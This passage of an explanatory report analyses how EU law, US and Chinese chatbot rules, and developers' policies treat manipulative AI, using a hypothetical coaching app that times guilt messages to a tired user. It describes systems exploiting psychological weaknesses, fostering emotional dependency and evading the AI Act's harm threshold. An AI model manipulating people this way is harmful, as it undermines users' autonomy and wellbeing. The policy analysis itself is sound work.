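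- **Significant harm.** The changed behaviour must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. A walk home and an evening of guilt almost certainly fall short of this.

Version B is therefore probably legal under the AI Act, although it would count as manipulation on most philosophical accounts. It could become illegal if the message pushed people into walking on injuries. In one of the Commission's examples, a well-being chatbot exploits users' weaknesses and gets some of them to exercise excessively without rest or water. The chatbot is illegal if serious health problems are reasonably likely and the provider hasn't taken suitable precautions, even if the provider meant well.

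The company might reply that any manipulation was incidental, which can be a defence if it has taken precautions against likely harm. That would be hard to argue for Version B, whose algorithm kept sending guilt messages because of their effect on tired people.

Article 5(1)(b) bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban also requires material distortion of behaviour and significant harm, but regulators don't have to show that the person was less able to make an informed decision. They may treat a harm as significant for a child even if it wouldn't be for an adult. The Commission's examples include a toy that rewards children for increasingly dangerous challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects.

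Mara's tiredness isn't on this list. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt may count as a specific economic situation, but the Commission excludes loneliness because anyone can experience it, and the same reasoning would exclude tiredness. Exploiting either can still break Article 5(1)(a) if the system meets all the elements of that ban.

Another part of Article 5 bans AI that infers emotions at work, with exceptions for medical and safety uses. The ban wouldn't stop Mara's employer from using the app to detect her tiredness. Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, explains in *Prohibited practices* that the ban covers inferences from biometric data, such as a face or voice, and doesn't treat fatigue as an emotion.

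### Problems with the ban

The Commission interprets "subliminal" to cover more than images that flash by too quickly to notice, which few steering systems use. Its examples include misdirection, or drawing attention to one thing so that people fail to notice another. Version A, which moves the taxi button into a menu, might count as misdirection, but it might not, since Mara can find the button by looking. The Commission also applies "subliminal" to influences on how people form values and opinions. In its legal analysis *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, FPF calls this test highly subjective and says it may be hard to apply.

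FPF also points out that a regulator has to establish many conditions. Besides the elements in the text, it must show a plausible causal link from the technique to the changed behaviour and from that behaviour to the harm. The Commission wants regulators to interpret the bans narrowly because they carry the highest fines, but also to take a comprehensive view of harm because the Act aims at a high level of protection. These instructions could conflict in a borderline case.

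Because of the harm threshold, the ban depends heavily on outcomes. The Commission describes a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to get people to stop smoking. The ban doesn't cover this chatbot, because any discomfort is temporary and outweighed by the health benefits. The Commission doesn't say whether users agreed to the techniques. In another example, a language-learning system uses subliminal techniques openly and with users' informed consent, and the Commission doesn't consider it manipulative. The second system respects its users' autonomy in a way that the first may not, but both are legal.

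Without a threshold, regulators might have to investigate every guilt-inducing reminder from a language app, and companies could face enormous fines for trivial offences. But the threshold also means that the AI Act gives people little protection from process harm, even though the Commission says the ban exists to protect their autonomy.

Effects that build up slowly are harder for the law to handle. The European Commission's *Recital 29*, the introductory text that explains the ban, includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". If a year of guilt messages made Mara seriously anxious, the ban could in principle apply. But someone would have to show that the messages were a plausible cause, and the company isn't responsible for events in her life that it couldn't reasonably foresee.

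In *Situating Vulnerability*, Xu, Ji and colleagues (2026) argue that this problem is typical of AI that acts like a caring companion. Each reply may be warm and appropriate while the whole series makes someone dependent or strengthens a delusion. They also criticise rules that rely on lists of vulnerable groups. No list is complete, and someone who was coping well in January may be vulnerable in March after a divorce or job loss. They want systems to respond to signs of a risky situation, with group membership as only one of them. But a system has to watch people closely to notice when they are vulnerable, and Version B uses the same information to decide when to act.

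The EU amended the AI Act in 2026 but left both bans on manipulation in place. According to Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026), the amendment adds two prohibitions that apply from 2 December 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that these concern sexual deepfakes and other intimate material made without consent.

The bans have had little testing. As of about June 2026, there had been no formal enforcement actions over prohibited practices, according to AI Law Wiki's *News EU AI Act Implementation Milestones 2026*. Anyone affected can complain to a national regulator, but they can't easily complain about a tactic they haven't noticed. The Commission's guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give the final interpretation.

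### Rules on interfaces

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms, such as social networks and marketplaces, from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, even if the harm isn't significant. It applies only to online platforms, and an app that simply coaches Mara probably isn't one. It also leaves out practices that EU consumer or privacy law already covers.

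The Digital Fairness Act, which the Commission proposed on 11 November 2026, would close much of this gap. Article 10 would forbid businesses from running online interfaces likely to deceive or manipulate consumers, or otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains that the proposal lists designs that would always be illegal, and that the Commission could extend the list. The Commission could also fine companies up to 6% of their worldwide turnover.

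Version B would be much easier to challenge under this law, because a regulator wouldn't have to prove significant harm. The proposal also defines vulnerability more broadly than existing consumer law does. Its definition includes any circumstance serious enough to impair someone's judgement, though one night of too little sleep may not qualify. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, welcome the recognition that vulnerability can come from personal circumstances, but leave open whether the proposal would protect people well enough when AI agents act for them.

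The rules for advertisers are weaker. The Commission's preferred option in its impact assessment included a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits consumers' vulnerabilities, but EU Internet Law & Policy Blog notes that the proposal doesn't contain one. The proposal would forbid companies to target ads at people they know with reasonable certainty to be minors, or to target ads using sensitive data. A taxi firm that used Mara's sleep records to target her might break the second rule if those records count as health data, but it might not if it inferred her tiredness from when she left the office.

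The proposal is not yet law. The European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and the rules would apply only a year after entering into force. *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026) reports the Commission's estimate that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion in harm to consumers each year, including lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, argues that the proposal still leaves users with too much responsibility for protecting themselves.

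### Rules on AI companions

Lawmakers have moved faster on chatbots that act as friends, especially for children. The EU's proposed KIDS Act, published on 17 September 2026, would require companion chatbots accessible to minors to avoid simulating relationships in ways "likely to create emotional dependencies". It would also apply to general chatbots. In *Europe Wants to Regulate AI Friends. But How Do You Curb Dependency?*, Roeingh (2026) sees this as a shift from regulating what chatbots tell children to regulating how they interact with them. But he asks where engagement ends and dependency begins, and how a company could test for a harm that may appear only after months of use.

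Several US states already have laws on companion chatbots. California's requires operators to remind users they know to be minors, at least every three hours, that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It also lets people sue companies without waiting for a regulator to act, as the journalist Jordan Mills (2026) explains in *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules*. That right could matter more than the size of any fine, given how little the AI Act's bans have been enforced. Mills also mentions that Italy fined the companion app Replika €5 million under privacy law, partly over its checks on users' ages.

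In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI that took a similar approach to breaks. The draft proposed a reminder after two hours of continuous use and would have required services to step in when users showed signs of dependence. An inspector can easily check whether the reminder appears, but it is much harder to check whether it helps, and a lonely user may dismiss it.

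Some people don't want more of these laws. Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*, counts nearly 100 chatbot safety bills in US states and warns of a patchwork that burdens companies without protecting children. She prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms, rather than age checks and blanket bans. Australia's government has proposed going further than most by banning chatbots that seek to create "emotional intimacy". Critics call the plan "Orwellian", according to TechRadar's *Australia government wants to ban AI chatbots that create 'emotional intimacy'*.

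### Developers' own rules

AI companies also publish rules for their own models, and some of these cover influence that the law allows. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave, around five values. One is human agency, and another is honesty and transparency. The foundation is faithfulness to human intent, and under the spec models should ordinarily treat a person's instructions as the clearest signal of what that person values. That would support a self-nudge, but it doesn't settle what a model should do when Mara's Thursday instructions contradict her Sunday ones.

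Anthropic's constitution, its equivalent document for Claude, deals with manipulation more directly. Claude may influence people by legitimate means, such as evidence, sound arguments, and appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant. It must not exploit psychological weaknesses or biases. It should also suspect manipulation if it wouldn't be comfortable telling people how it was influencing them, or would expect them to be upset if they found out. Version B fails this test, since Mara would probably be upset to learn why the message came when it did. If the app announced its tactics, the test might miss them, but the rule against exploiting weaknesses would still apply.

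Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework addresses a much larger danger. It sets a risk threshold for models that someone could misuse to substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes situations, causing harm on a severe scale. A model that reaches the threshold needs stronger safety measures. Mara's app wouldn't come near that threshold, nor would many systems that do a little harm to a lot of people.

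Companies write these rules themselves and can change them, and training doesn't guarantee that a model will follow them, as Sharma and colleagues' test of a reply-scoring model showed. The rules also apply only to the developer's own models. If the company behind Mara's app used Claude to write a bank of messages, Claude might refuse to write the guilt-inducing ones. But an employee could add one by hand, and Claude's constitution wouldn't apply to the simple algorithm that picks the messages.
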